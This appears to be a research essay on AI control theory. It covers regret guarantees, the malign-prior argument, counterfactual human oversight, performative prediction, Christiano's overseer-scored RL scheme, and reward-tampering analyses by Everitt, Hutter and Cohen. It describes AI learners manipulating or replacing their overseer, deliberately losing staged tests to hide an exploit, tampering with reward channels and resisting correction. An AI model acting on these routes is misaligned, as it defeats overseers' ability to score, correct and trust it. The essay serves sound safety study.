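The set of experts is the comparison class. The definition doesn't require the outcomes to follow any pattern, and an opponent may choose them to make the predictor do badly.

She can keep her regret low by moving her trust gradually towards the experts who have done well. She gives all N experts the same weight at the start. After each round she multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small number that sets how fast she reacts, and in the next round she follows each expert with a probability proportional to his weight. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook of 2006 contains the standard theorem about this method, which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates for use in a problem about bidding. If every loss lies between 0 and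 1, her expected regret is at most

(ln N)/η + Tη/8.

The first term is the extra loss from not knowing at the start which expert is best, and the second is from reacting to every outcome, including the misleading ones. Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms equal, and their sum is then √((T ln N)/2).

With about a million experts (2²⁰) and 10,000 rounds, ln N is 13.86 and the bound is about 263, or 0.026 per round. The best η is about 0.105, so an expert that is completely wrong in a round loses a tenth of its weight, and one that has been completely wrong in 100 more rounds than a rival has about 1/37,000 of the rival's weight. Squaring the number of experts, to about a trillion, raises the bound only to 372.

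Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the forecaster can keep her regret even lower, to at most ln N (13.9 in the example), however many rounds she plays.

Christiano recommends online guarantees of this kind in *Online guarantees and AI control*. He also considers batch guarantees, under which a predictor trained on enough examples does nearly as well as the best in its class on new examples from the same distribution. He thinks batch guarantees are almost impossible to use rigorously, because data that arrive after training normally come from a different distribution. An online guarantee applies to any sequence. Low regret is also easier to achieve in prediction, because once the next item arrives the learner can see how every expert would have done. An agent that sees only the result of its own action has to try the options one by one, and its regret can grow in proportion to the size of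 the class.

### When the errors fall

A regret bound limits total regret but not when it occurs. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 rounds are decisions about whether to shut down a reactor and the other 9,800 are routine. A learner that matches the best expert on every routine round but is completely wrong about the reactor every time has a regret of at most 200, which is within the bound of 263.

Christiano describes a worse case, in which the predictor can exceed even that allowance. The predictor is assumed only to do as well overall as any strategy a human could carry out, and to be able to predict some trivial detail that looks random to humans. Each correct prediction of that detail offsets one completely wrong answer about something important. If the trivial details outnumber the important decisions, the predictor can get every important decision wrong and still match the humans' overall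 score.

Christiano finds this behaviour very unnatural for a predictor, and proposes to exclude it by enlarging the comparison class. The predictor should do as well as every simple modification of itself, including any strategy a human could follow while consulting it. A human could use the predictor for trivial details and ordinary judgment for important decisions, and would easily outperform a predictor that sabotages those decisions. He calls the approach "unsatisfying", "to say the least". The predictor can no longer offset bad predictions on important decisions with good ones on trivial details, but it still has some regret against the larger class, and that regret can still fall on any decision.

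In *The state of the steering problem* he lists the assumptions his proposals make to avoid this problem. One is that the learner's total error is very small. Another is that it makes most of its errors early, so people can supervise it closely at first and then relax. The third is that no small set of decisions is critical, so the project can survive a few bad ones. The proposals need only one of these to hold. He would prefer systems that survive a modest number of failures at the worst possible moments, and he warns that failures may be correlated across different AIs, which would make running several a weaker defence.

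In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano rejects the plan of training the system until it stops making errors and only then using it, because some features of the domain will not have appeared in the training data, however thorough the training was. He also points out that a single error can mean many bad decisions, because the learner corrects itself only when it gets feedback. If people check a random 1% of its decisions, each error leads on average to 99 unnoticed bad decisions before someone catches one.

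Christiano's example is his own scheme for checking answers that a person can't check directly. A trainer asks an AI whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd, then asks the same question about each half of the range and checks that the three answers fit together. The trainer picks one half at random, splits it again, and continues until one number is left, which a person can check by hand. Suppose the AI wrongly counts 1 as a prime but is otherwise faultless. Its answers all fit together, but its answer to the original question is wrong. The person discovers the mistake only if the random path ends at 1, which has a probability of 1 in 8,000, so the AI would give the wrong answer about 8,000 times, on average, before anyone corrected it. Christiano concludes that a trainer needs some way of finding the cases most likely to be surprising.

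### Predictors that can decline to answer

A learner could find those cases itself by noticing when its data fit more than one explanation. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, retell a parable about a neural network that the US army built to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. The network did suspiciously well because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, and it had learned to measure brightness. A better learner would have noticed that either brightness or the type of tank could explain the labels, and asked how to label an American tank in sunshine.

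In "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, the learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and answers only when they all agree. Otherwise it outputs a special symbol meaning "I don't know", and a person supplies the label. KWIK guarantees a limit on how often this happens, and under the right conditions the learner makes no critical errors.

Suppose there are 1,048,576 (2^20) hypotheses, each of which gives a definite yes or no, and one of which is always right. A learner that follows the majority of the surviving hypotheses makes at most 20 mistakes, because every mistake eliminates at least half of them. A KWIK learner makes no mistakes, but it may have to request 1,048,575 labels, because each label may eliminate only one hypothesis.

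Taylor and colleagues list other limits. Researchers know efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few dimensions. The method also needs realisability, the assumption that the true process is among the hypotheses. If it isn't, the hypotheses can all give the same wrong answer. An "agnostic" variant relaxes this assumption, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with dimension, even for linear rules. The regret bound is appealing largely because it doesn't need realisability, though even the best expert in a poor class may forecast badly.

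A compromise is to treat catastrophic errors separately. *Online Learning 2* proposes subtracting a heavily weighted term for catastrophic risk from the learner's reward, and using a second input distribution that gives more weight to cases likely to be catastrophic. The learner has to guess this distribution, and the proposal requires the guess to contain "a grain of truth" from the start, meaning that at least a known fraction of it matches the right distribution.

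### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, deals with realisability by taking the largest class he could. Its hypotheses are all the computable ones, meaning every probability distribution over sequences that some program can generate. Each gets a prior weight that halves with every extra bit in its program, so a hypothesis with a 1,000-bit program starts with a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The predictor then uses the weighted average of all of them, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the Bayes mixture:

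ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x).

Here x is a sequence, ν(x) is the probability that hypothesis ν gives it, and w_ν is that hypothesis's weight. Seeing more of the sequence shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it well. (AIXI, an idealised agent, chooses its actions with a similar mixture.)

No term in the sum is negative, so the mixture gives any sequence at least w_μ times the probability that the true distribution μ gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total logarithmic penalty exceeds μ's by at most ln(1/w_μ), however long the sequence is. With N equally weighted hypotheses, this error bound is ln N, the same as for the experts.

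If the sequence is deterministic, the probabilities that the mixture puts on wrong next items also sum to at most ln(1/w_μ) over all time. For a 1,000-bit program this bound is about 693, so the mixture can give wrong items a total probability of one half or more at most 1,386 times in an infinite sequence. For random sequences, a similar bound holds on average for the distance between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* credits Solomonoff with the original result, which bounds the total squared error in terms of the length of the shortest program for the true distribution.

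Bayesian bounds of this kind require the prior to give some weight to the process that generates the data, but here that process only has to be computable. The predictor itself isn't computable, so no machine can run it. An approximation that a machine can run covers a smaller class of processes, which may leave out the true one. A world that contained a true Solomonoff predictor and responded to its forecasts would also fall outside the class of computable processes, because no program could simulate it.

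### A human in the counterfactual loop

Christiano mainly uses a predictor to let one person oversee far more decisions than anyone could review. In *Human in counterfactual loop* he considers an autonomous system that trades assets. A simple rule, such as buying whatever should be worth more tomorrow, will sometimes fail, because the asset may be frozen or the purchase may cause a legal or ethical problem. A human supervisor would object to such purchases, but is expensive and slow.

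Whenever the system needs a judgment, it tosses a biased coin that lands heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. If the coin lands heads, the system consults the human, who gets the relevant background and can take hours to answer. Either way, the system predicts what the human would say if consulted, and acts on that prediction. The predictor must not be able to tell how the coin will land. The occasional real consultations give the predictor something definite to predict, supply its training data, and keep the human in practice.

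With a strong predictor, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a decision the human would also have got wrong. A weak predictor makes mistakes a human would catch, but it doesn't introduce preferences of its own. In *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano calls the predictor-based solution promising but unsatisfying, since it needs a very powerful predictor. The solution's great advantage over the question-answering scheme is that people can train and test the box directly on the predictions that matter.

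Rare consultation makes the timing problem worse, however. At a consultation rate of 0.001%, each error the learner counts corresponds to about 100,000 bad decisions. Ten thousand consultations would cover a billion decisions, and a regret of 263 on the consulted ones would mean a loss of about 26 million overall. That is only 2.6% of the decisions, but someone needs to know which ones they are.

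In a comment, Yudkowsky (2015) questioned the claim that such a system fails catastrophically only if its prediction is wrong or if a system that really consulted the human would also fail. He doubted that the two systems are so alike. A human who really answers a hundred questions in a row remembers the first 99. The human whose answer the system predicts may never have seen them, and so may answer the hundredth differently. Supplying background with each question, as Christiano suggests, meets part of this objection. But a human who reads a summary of 99 decisions is a weaker safeguard than one who made them, particularly if the system that made the decisions also writes the summary.

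### Hypotheses that contain agents

The error bound for Solomonoff induction does not rule out the failure described in the malign-prior argument. The mixture includes every computable universe, and some universes with short descriptions will contain intelligent life. The inhabitants of one might work out that somebody elsewhere is using such a predictor for important decisions. They could then make part of their universe display the sequence the predictor is watching, item by item, and switch to a different item when that would serve their purposes. The program that simulates their universe and reads off the display is a hypothesis in the mixture, and it predicts perfectly until the switch.

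If two hypotheses have made the same predictions, the ratio of their weights stays where the prior put it. If the agents' program is 20 bits longer than the honest one, it has about a millionth of the weight and hardly affects the prediction. The argument therefore depends on how the two lengths compare. The honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and where in it the sequence comes from, which could take many bits. The agents' program only has to specify simple laws and the location of the display, because the agents themselves choose which sequence to copy. Nobody can calculate either length, and intuitions about them differ.

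*Handling adversarial errors* makes a related point more simply. A Bayesian learner may give substantial weight to the hypothesis that its world is a simulation that will soon stop or change, since almost no evidence bears on it. Christiano also imagines aliens who breed humans to solve puzzles. The humans would come to care about many things besides puzzles, and some, on learning what the puzzles were for, might give a wrong answer to escape. He thinks that selecting models for good performance could also produce a model that behaves this way.

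He replies that such failures are limited in number, because each time the simulation fails to stop, the learner shifts weight away from that hypothesis. We can quantify this with the error bound, which also holds from the middle of a sequence if the current weights replace the prior ones. (*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* studies the errors that remain after part of a sequence.) If the honest hypothesis currently has 1% of the weight, the expected total future error is at most ln 100, or about 4.6. A system that can survive a handful of bad predictions is therefore safe from the agents. The reply fails if one bad prediction can do irreversible damage or disable the feedback that would have corrected the next one.

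Another reply is to consult a human whenever the hypotheses disagree, as a KWIK learner does. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* refines Christiano's idea of asking a human the questions on which several predictors differ, where one predictor is good and the rest may be arbitrarily malicious. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* considers a learner that imitates a human demonstrator and asks for help when it is unsure. It bounds the probability of an event when the imitator acts throughout, provided the event would be very unlikely if the demonstrator acted throughout instead. Both approaches need a good hypothesis to be in the set, so they too depend on realisability.

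The argument is also about an ideal predictor with unlimited computation. To represent the agents' hypothesis, a real network would have to simulate a universe or find a shortcut to the same predictions, and learning the sequence directly would surely take less computation. Christiano's puzzle-solvers are harder to dismiss on these grounds, since they require only a capable model that performs well in training for its own reasons.

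### Forecasts that change the outcome

Problems can arise even without distant agents if the predictor's own forecasts affect what happens. Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts on the assumption that the forecasts don't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956 and that most later work on scoring rules also makes it.

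Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens without it. In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability of a run then becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast p is honest if it is still accurate after publication, meaning f(p) = p. Three forecasts meet this condition: 10%, 60% and 90%.

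None of them minimises the Brier penalty from the previous section. The average penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% or 90%, and 0.24 for one of 60%. But if the AI announces a run with certainty, the true probability rises to 94.6% and the average penalty is 0.054, the lowest it can achieve. This forecast is slightly inaccurate and very probably ruins the bank, but it scores best because it makes the outcome more predictable.

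Changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem in general. For any strictly proper rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case in which only one honest forecast exists and another forecast scores better. They also show that, if one draws the function f at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest (leaving aside forecasts of 0% or 100%). The gap between the forecast and the resulting truth is at most

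L_f × L_G / γ.

L_f measures how strongly forecasts move outcomes. L_G measures how much the best attainable score varies with the true probability, and hence how much there is to gain by moving it. γ measures how heavily the rule penalises a misreport. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, a rule can be designed to make the gap arbitrarily small. This is impossible with three or more outcomes. In their simulations with a quadratic rule, errors above 5–10% were common, though these were toy problems and don't show how much influence real forecasts have. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model where the user can audit forecasts.

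The alternative is to change what the learner optimises. An ordinary online learner compares its forecast with what other forecasts would have scored on the outcome that actually occurred, so it gets no credit for having made that outcome more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues show that learners with low regret in this sense end up at or near honest forecasts, as do prediction markets and predictors repeatedly retrained on the latest outcomes. Christiano had earlier drawn a similar distinction in *Online guarantees and AI control*, between a guarantee that the agent does well against a fixed sequence of payoff functions and a guarantee that it does well when its own choices determine which payoff function it faces. He expected the first to be easier to achieve and more useful for control.

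Honest forecasts can still be harmful. If the newspaper keeps retraining its AI on the outcomes, a first guess below 60% drifts down to 10% and one above 60% drifts up to 90%. The 90% forecast is accurate and a run is likely, even though nothing in the training rewarded the AI for causing one. The counterfactual oracle avoids this by scoring only forecasts that nobody reads. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that Christiano's counterfactual oversight applies the same method to imitating a human. For this to work, the system should hide its prediction from the human whenever it actually consults her, because the prediction could influence her answer.

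### Language models as predictors to condition

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask what people could safely do with such a model if prediction were all it did. They start from the example in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, where the vault's AI predicts a camera's footage. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns events into internet text and then into a training set. Predicting that text well requires some model of the people who write it and the world around them.

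Prompting the model then conditions it. The user supplies some text, and the model predicts what would come next in a world where that text had entered the data. To get a year of research in a few minutes, the user could condition the model on a researcher starting a project and ask it to predict what she would have written twelve months later.

Prompting is difficult because a prompt supplies only an observation and the model infers the rest. In Hubinger's example, the prompt is a report that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him may infer that he went home to his family, but a model with data on his childhood there may infer an earthquake. A user also cannot condition the model directly on a fact such as "the diamond is in the vault", only on text or images that report it. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about prompts that lead the model to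 infer an AI author. If a prompt calls for extraordinarily good research, the model may infer that a powerful AI wrote the research and imitate that AI, including any malign intentions. They recommend conditioning on humans doing difficult work in a world without such systems.

Hubinger and colleagues need to assume more than predictive accuracy. They write that if we know only that a model was trained on prediction, we can't safely do anything with it, because it might behave arbitrarily on unfamiliar inputs. They therefore assume that it generalises as a predictor would, and that it makes each prediction as good as possible without shaping early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. They describe the model as inferring hidden states of the world from what it has read, but in the forum version they told a sceptical reader that this is only a way of thinking about the predictor and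 that they don't expect to find such a mechanism inside it.

#### What post-training does to the predictor

Most people use models that have been through post-training, and Hubinger and colleagues were themselves unsure whether a model still counts as a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one idealised case it does. Developers often penalise the model for moving away from its pretrained distribution. If π₀(x) is the pretrained probability of a response x, r(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model gives x a probability proportional to

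π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β).

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If a bad answer with reward 0 starts at 90% probability and a good answer with reward 1 starts at 10%, training with β = 0.25 raises the good answer to 86%. Without the penalty, the model would put all its probability on the highest-reward answer, and its distribution would no longer describe any uncertainty about what to predict.

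Experimental evidence partly supports the conditioning view. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan et al., 2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared, although the code was the same. A predictor that infers what sort of author to imitate would behave in much the same way.

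Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is harder to describe as conditioning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the pretrained models solved more problems when given enough attempts. Training therefore seemed mainly to have concentrated probability on solutions that the predictor could already produce. *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), reports that longer training on more varied tasks produced solutions that the starting model did not find in any number of attempts tested. If that holds widely, conditioning is a poor description of heavily trained models. GPT-4's loss of calibration after post-training is also evidence against reading a finished model's probabilities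 as forecasts of text.

### Experiments on trained predictors

Researchers can test how close a trained network comes to ideal prediction by choosing a task for which they can calculate the ideal. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on sequences of inputs and outputs, each generated by a new random linear function in 20 dimensions. The network learned to infer a function from the examples in a sequence. With its weights fixed, it predicted the next output of functions it had not seen in training about as accurately as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line.

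In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of functions in the training data. With few functions, the network behaved like a Bayesian predictor whose only hypotheses were the functions it had trained on, and it did badly on new ones. Above a threshold of around 2¹⁴ functions, in eight dimensions, it behaved like a Bayesian predictor that treated all linear functions as possible, and it did well on new ones. A Bayesian predictor limited to the training functions would have given the new ones no weight, so the network avoided a failure of realisability by departing from the ideal. This is encouraging, but we could not have predicted it from any theorem about the ideal predictor.

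Large language models fit the Bayesian description less well. A Bayesian who samples the next few items from her own forecast and adds them to the sequence should not, on average, change her forecast for later items, since she has learned nothing new. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this property on simple synthetic data and found that several models violated it.

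In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured regret directly by having language models make repeated decisions against sequences of losses, some random and some chosen by an opponent who adapted to the model. GPT-4's regret usually grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as a low-regret learner's should, but they also found simple sequences on which it did not. An online guarantee has to hold for every sequence, so one such failure refutes it for that model, whatever its average performance. Park and colleagues also trained transformers with a loss function based on regret.

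## A box that earns reward

A reinforcement learner receives only the reward for what it did, whereas a predictor is given the right answer after each guess. In *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, Christiano poses the steering problem for a black-box reinforcement learner.

The learner goes through a series of episodes and tries to earn a high total reward. In each episode, it interacts with an environment it doesn't know and eventually receives a reward. For example, a warehouse could treat each working day as an episode and the number of orders shipped on time as the reward.

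A learner is competitive with a fixed policy if, on every sequence of episodes, it earns almost as much in total as the policy would have earned by acting in every episode. The shortfall is called the learner's regret. A human-level learner is competitive with the behaviour of a particular human. Suppose Hugh would ship 900 orders a day on time, or 270,000 over 300 days. A learner with a regret of at most 5,000 against Hugh ships at least 265,000 on time. It may lose most of the 5,000 in the first weeks, which is why Christiano treats regret as a measure of training time.

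As with predictors, he thinks it is more useful to make the stronger assumption that the learner is also competitive with any simple modification of itself that a human could describe and implement. If the warehouse learner would ship 20 more orders a day by loading the heaviest parcels first and otherwise following its own plan, it falls 6,000 orders short over 300 days, which breaks a guarantee to fall at most 5,000 short. The guarantee must allow more regret for more complex modifications. The stronger standard rises as the learner improves, whereas a learner that has overtaken Hugh easily meets the weaker one.

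Christiano calls this ability "almost a non-assumption". An algorithm that performs well across many real environments could probably perform well in a series of episodes, so anyone who can build powerful AI of any kind can probably build this box. The definition also covers some supervised learning, such as a search for good ways to use a scratchpad.

The same generality makes the box the hardest case. The programmer can rely on very little except that it pursues reward, perhaps by means nobody understands. Christiano's worry about growth-maximising corporations therefore applies directly to the box. He expects people will probably learn to build equally effective agents that serve their owners before such learners become dangerous, but he would be more comfortable knowing how to do so now.

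He does make one assumption that he admits looks optimistic, which is that the learner maximises its reward in each episode separately and never gives up reward in one episode to earn more in another. (Real episodes may be linked in ways the developer didn't intend.)

### An overseer who scores the answers

The mechanism in *Steps towards safe AI from online learning* uses the shortest possible episode, with one question, one answer and one score.

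1. The learner receives a question, such as which firm should repair the town's bridge, and proposes an answer.
2. On a random sample of occasions, the system shows the question and answer to Hugh, the overseer, before releasing the answer.
3. Hugh may put any number of questions to weaker copies of the learner, for example whether the firm's price for steel is realistic. (The copies are weaker in that Hugh has one level less of this help when he scores them.)
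4. He gives the answer a score between −1 and 1. Half the time, the system adds the score to the record from which the learner learns.
5. The system picks one of Hugh's own questions at random and repeats the process with the copy's answer. It stops at copies whose answers Hugh scores unaided.

The surrounding program acts by asking the learner "What should the AI do?" and carrying out the answer. The learner is good at earning high scores, and nearly everything else depends on how Hugh assigns them. Since he scores only a sample of the answers, he can spend a long time on each one he scores, as in the counterfactual consultation of the previous section.

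Hugh can, for instance, wait until the bridge is open before scoring the plan. Waiting gives him better evidence, but a long delay favours plans that interfere with the scoring, for example by replacing Hugh with a more agreeable rater. Christiano suggests that one AI devise the plan while another helps Hugh check early on that the plan won't compromise his judgment. Christiano also wants honest answers to earn nearly the maximum reward, and detected manipulation to earn very little. If an honest answer earns 0.9, a successful manipulation 1 and a failed one −1, manipulation has the higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than 95% of the time.

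If Hugh can't score an answer, he can ask for a better alternative and compare the two. He can also have a second AI of similar ability look for flaws in the argument for a plan. He can examine the process that produced a judgment if nobody can argue about the judgment directly. Christiano imagines a machine telling a society of blind people that a picture shows a horse. It can't point to the picture, but it can show that its training made it answer "horse" reliably for pictures with that label, that the labels were correct, and that the new picture resembles the old ones.

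### Christiano's four problems

Christiano reviews the scheme in *Challenges for safe AI from RL* and finds four problems, none of which he considers fatal. He still wouldn't want to rely on the scheme, and would much prefer a real security argument to an incomplete list of problems that don't seem fatal.

**Maximisation.** The learner has an incentive to find the answer with the highest score, which need not be the best answer. It might exploit Hugh's biases, threaten to retaliate for a low score, or break into the computer that records the scores. Christiano's main defence is to have other AIs patch weaknesses in advance and flag manipulative answers before Hugh reads them. Those assistants could manipulate him too, so each must be safer than the AI it checks, perhaps because it has less time to think or can send only short messages. The chain ends with an assistant that Hugh can safely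 judge alone. This defence works only if warning of an exploit is easier than carrying it out. Christiano finds this plausible because every error he has come across was easier to point out than to exploit, but that is weak evidence about errors nobody has come across yet.

An AI's abilities might develop unevenly, so that it learns to expand its influence before it can communicate with people or predict what they would approve of. Christiano replies that developers badly want AI that understands people, and that a crude understanding may be enough. An AI could explain its plans to people if it had a rough idea of their preferences and modelled them as somehow able to tell whether a claim is true. Language models have so far developed in the favourable order, since they learn from human writing before anyone trains them to act. Christiano is less sure that an AI able to find good plans will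 also be able to justify them, and thinks only experiments can settle this.

An AI that respects human values may lose to one that simply acquires resources, because it has to learn those values from people and work out how to promote them. Christiano replies that the AI could follow a strategy hardly more complicated than acquiring resources. It would acquire them, do nothing really objectionable, keep its user safe, and eventually ask the user what to do with them. Since this strategy is available, a good learner should receive feedback at least as good as the strategy would earn. That is reassuring only if the overseer recognises objectionable behaviour. Christiano sets aside the possibility that the best way to gain power is to do terrible things, such as starting wars, because people would have to coordinate against that with or without AI.

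**Inscrutable plans.** Hugh can reward good plans only if he can recognise them when somebody explains them to him. An AI may reason with concepts that correspond to nothing in human thought. People could often check that such a concept predicts well without understanding it. In the worst case, the best plan and the process that produced it are both incomprehensible, nobody can tell whether the plan is safe until afterwards, and no AI that is easier to understand can make it safe. Christiano thinks this is unlikely but says he has no compelling argument against it. He notes that a plan that merely killed everyone would not be a problem in this sense, since nobody would then mistakenly give it a high score.

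### A harmless chance to cheat

Christiano's second defence against maximisation is a safety valve, in which the overseers give the learner every opportunity to earn reward by attacking the scoring process in a setting where success does no damage. For example, they might stage an argument in which the learner has more time and information than its opponent but must defend an obviously false claim. If the learner wins, the overseers have found a flaw in their judgment and can correct it.

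A learner might lose the staged argument on purpose to save its trick for later. Christiano argues that a good episodic learner won't do this. If it passed up too many such chances, a simple modification would have earned considerably more reward on some sequence of episodes, and the learner would not meet the stronger guarantee.

The weaker guarantee isn't enough. Hugh doesn't know the trick and would also lose the staged arguments, so a learner could deliberately lose all of them and still be competitive with him.

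The stronger guarantee works because it holds the sequence of episodes fixed. Suppose that in an ordinary episode an honest answer earns 0.9, and a trick that fools Hugh raises this to 1. The learner first faces 100 staged arguments, worth 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and then 10,000 ordinary episodes. If the overseers would fix the flaw as soon as they saw the trick, using it in a staged argument would earn 1 but make it useless afterwards. Saving it for the ordinary episodes would earn an extra 0.1 each time, or 1,000 in all, so a learner that planned across episodes would save it.

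The regret calculation uses the episodes as they actually happened, with the flaw still in place, and leaves out the repair. On those episodes, the learner would have earned 100 more by also using the trick in the staged arguments. If the guarantee allows a regret of only 50 against this modification, the learner has broken it. Christiano's argument is therefore valid for a learner that treats episodes as separate, but his premise already excludes the strategic patience he is worried about. A premise of high total reward wouldn't exclude it, because the patient learner earns more in total.

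Two gaps remain even with the premise. First, if the guarantee allows a regret of 200, the learner can deliberately lose all 100 arguments. Second, the modification must be one that a human could describe and implement. "Use the trick you use elsewhere" is simple enough once the learner has used the trick, but otherwise a human would have to find another way to elicit it.

### What an ideal reward maximiser would do

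Tampering can be studied without an overseer's scheme, by asking what a perfectly competent reward maximiser would do in a world that contains its own reward mechanism. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, define misalignment as the expected difference between the agent's utility function and its designer's, averaged over the histories that the agent's own behaviour produces. With both functions on the same scale, they show that

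value to the designer ≥ value by the agent's own measure − misalignment.

If the agent achieves 2 by its own measure and the misalignment is 0.5, the designer gets at least 1.5. If the misalignment is 3, the guaranteed minimum drops to −1, though the designer may still do much better than that. Everitt and Hutter observe that most current systems have goals that would be poor if optimised to the extreme, but are still useful because they can't optimise that far.

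To find the sources of misalignment, they draw a graph of what causes what, and ask of each part whether it could mislead the agent or whether the agent could alter it. For a reward function that designers fix in advance, they find three places where things go wrong:

- The agent may change the reward signal itself. In their hypothetical example, an automated system administrator discovers that one variable in memory matches its reward. It sets the variable to an enormous value and encrypts the machine so that nobody can lower it.
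- It may replace the function that computes the reward, or the function may be wrong from the start. A real agent that was supposed to win a boat race in the game CoastRunners went round in a small circle instead, hitting the same targets for points and crashing into other boats.
- It may interfere with its observations. A surveillance agent rewarded for seeing less crime could black out its cameras.

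Most of the report's examples of tampering in AI systems are hypothetical, while several of its examples of badly specified rewards are real. Its successor, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), argues that people can plainly see how tampering would raise reward, so a future system designed to maximise reward could see it too.

One remedy changes what the agent maximises. A standard agent maximises the sum of the rewards it will receive,

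Σ γᵏ rₖ,

where rₖ is the reward at step k and γ is a factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Everitt and Hutter would have it predict future histories and evaluate them with the reward function it has now, Rₜ:

Σ γᵏ Rₜ(history up to step k).

The system administrator would then predict a future in which the machine is encrypted and the variable is huge, and today's function would give that future a low value. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this principle current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. It removes the agent's incentive to tamper with the function, but the agent still has an incentive to falsify its observations, because today's function is applied to what the agent predicts it will observe.

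An agent that foresees changes to its goal also has a reason to prevent them. This is desirable if the change is an accident, but less so if the designer is correcting the goal. The remedy also requires access to the agent's model of the world, to separate predicting outcomes from evaluating them, so a programmer with only Christiano's black box can't apply it.

#### The number and the thing it measures

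*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent would face this problem even with a perfect measure of what people want. In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Michael Cohen describes a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is, compared with how good it could be, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent has to learn from experience what its reward depends on.

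Everything the agent has seen is consistent with its reward depending on either the number on the box or the number the camera records. The two numbers differ only if something comes between the box and the camera, so the agent could find out which one determines its reward by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens.

Suppose the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 10% probability, earns 0.6 per step and has 1,000 steps left. If the hypothesis is right, the card adds 0.4 per step, or 400 in total, which at 10% probability is an expected gain of 40. If it is wrong, the agent loses at most 0.6 by trying the card for one step. The experiment is therefore worth running, and if it succeeds, the agent has no further use for the box. The agent could not have learned from any observation that its designers cared about the state of the world and sent the reward only as a message about it.

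An agent that wants its reward to stay at the maximum then has a reason to stop people from taking the card away. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The argument assumes that the agent thinks of the camera hypothesis and takes it seriously, plans far ahead, and has some way to reach the reward channel and keep control of it. The conclusion also concerns an agent that plans to maximise reward, and whether training produces one is a separate question.

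### Keeping the learner close to a trusted predictor

The penalty that keeps a language model near its pretrained distribution also limits reward maximisation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies how reliable this limit is when the pretrained model is a Bayesian predictor of trusted humans.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence an observer watching the actions could expect to gain that the trained learner, not the predictor, chose them. It can be small even if the learner behaves as no human would. Suppose the trusted humans never pull a certain lever, but the predictor is uncertain of this and gives the lever a probability of 1 in 1,000. A learner that pulls it with the same probability has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the humans.

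Cohen and colleagues show that a learner could exploit this uncertainty on a large scale. Their argument uses the same mathematics as the malign-prior argument in the previous section, with a reward-seeking learner in place of the distant agents. For every hypothesis about how the humans behave, there is a second that agrees with it until some unprecedented event and predicts reward-maximising behaviour from then on. If describing the event and the search for high reward takes 30 extra bits of program, the predictor must give the second hypothesis at least 2⁻³⁰ times the weight of the first. The learner can therefore start maximising reward after the event with a one-off penalty of about 30 bits, or 21 nats (the same quantity in natural logarithms).

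More training data hardly helps, because the argument needs only a simple, new event. Such events become more complex with time, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

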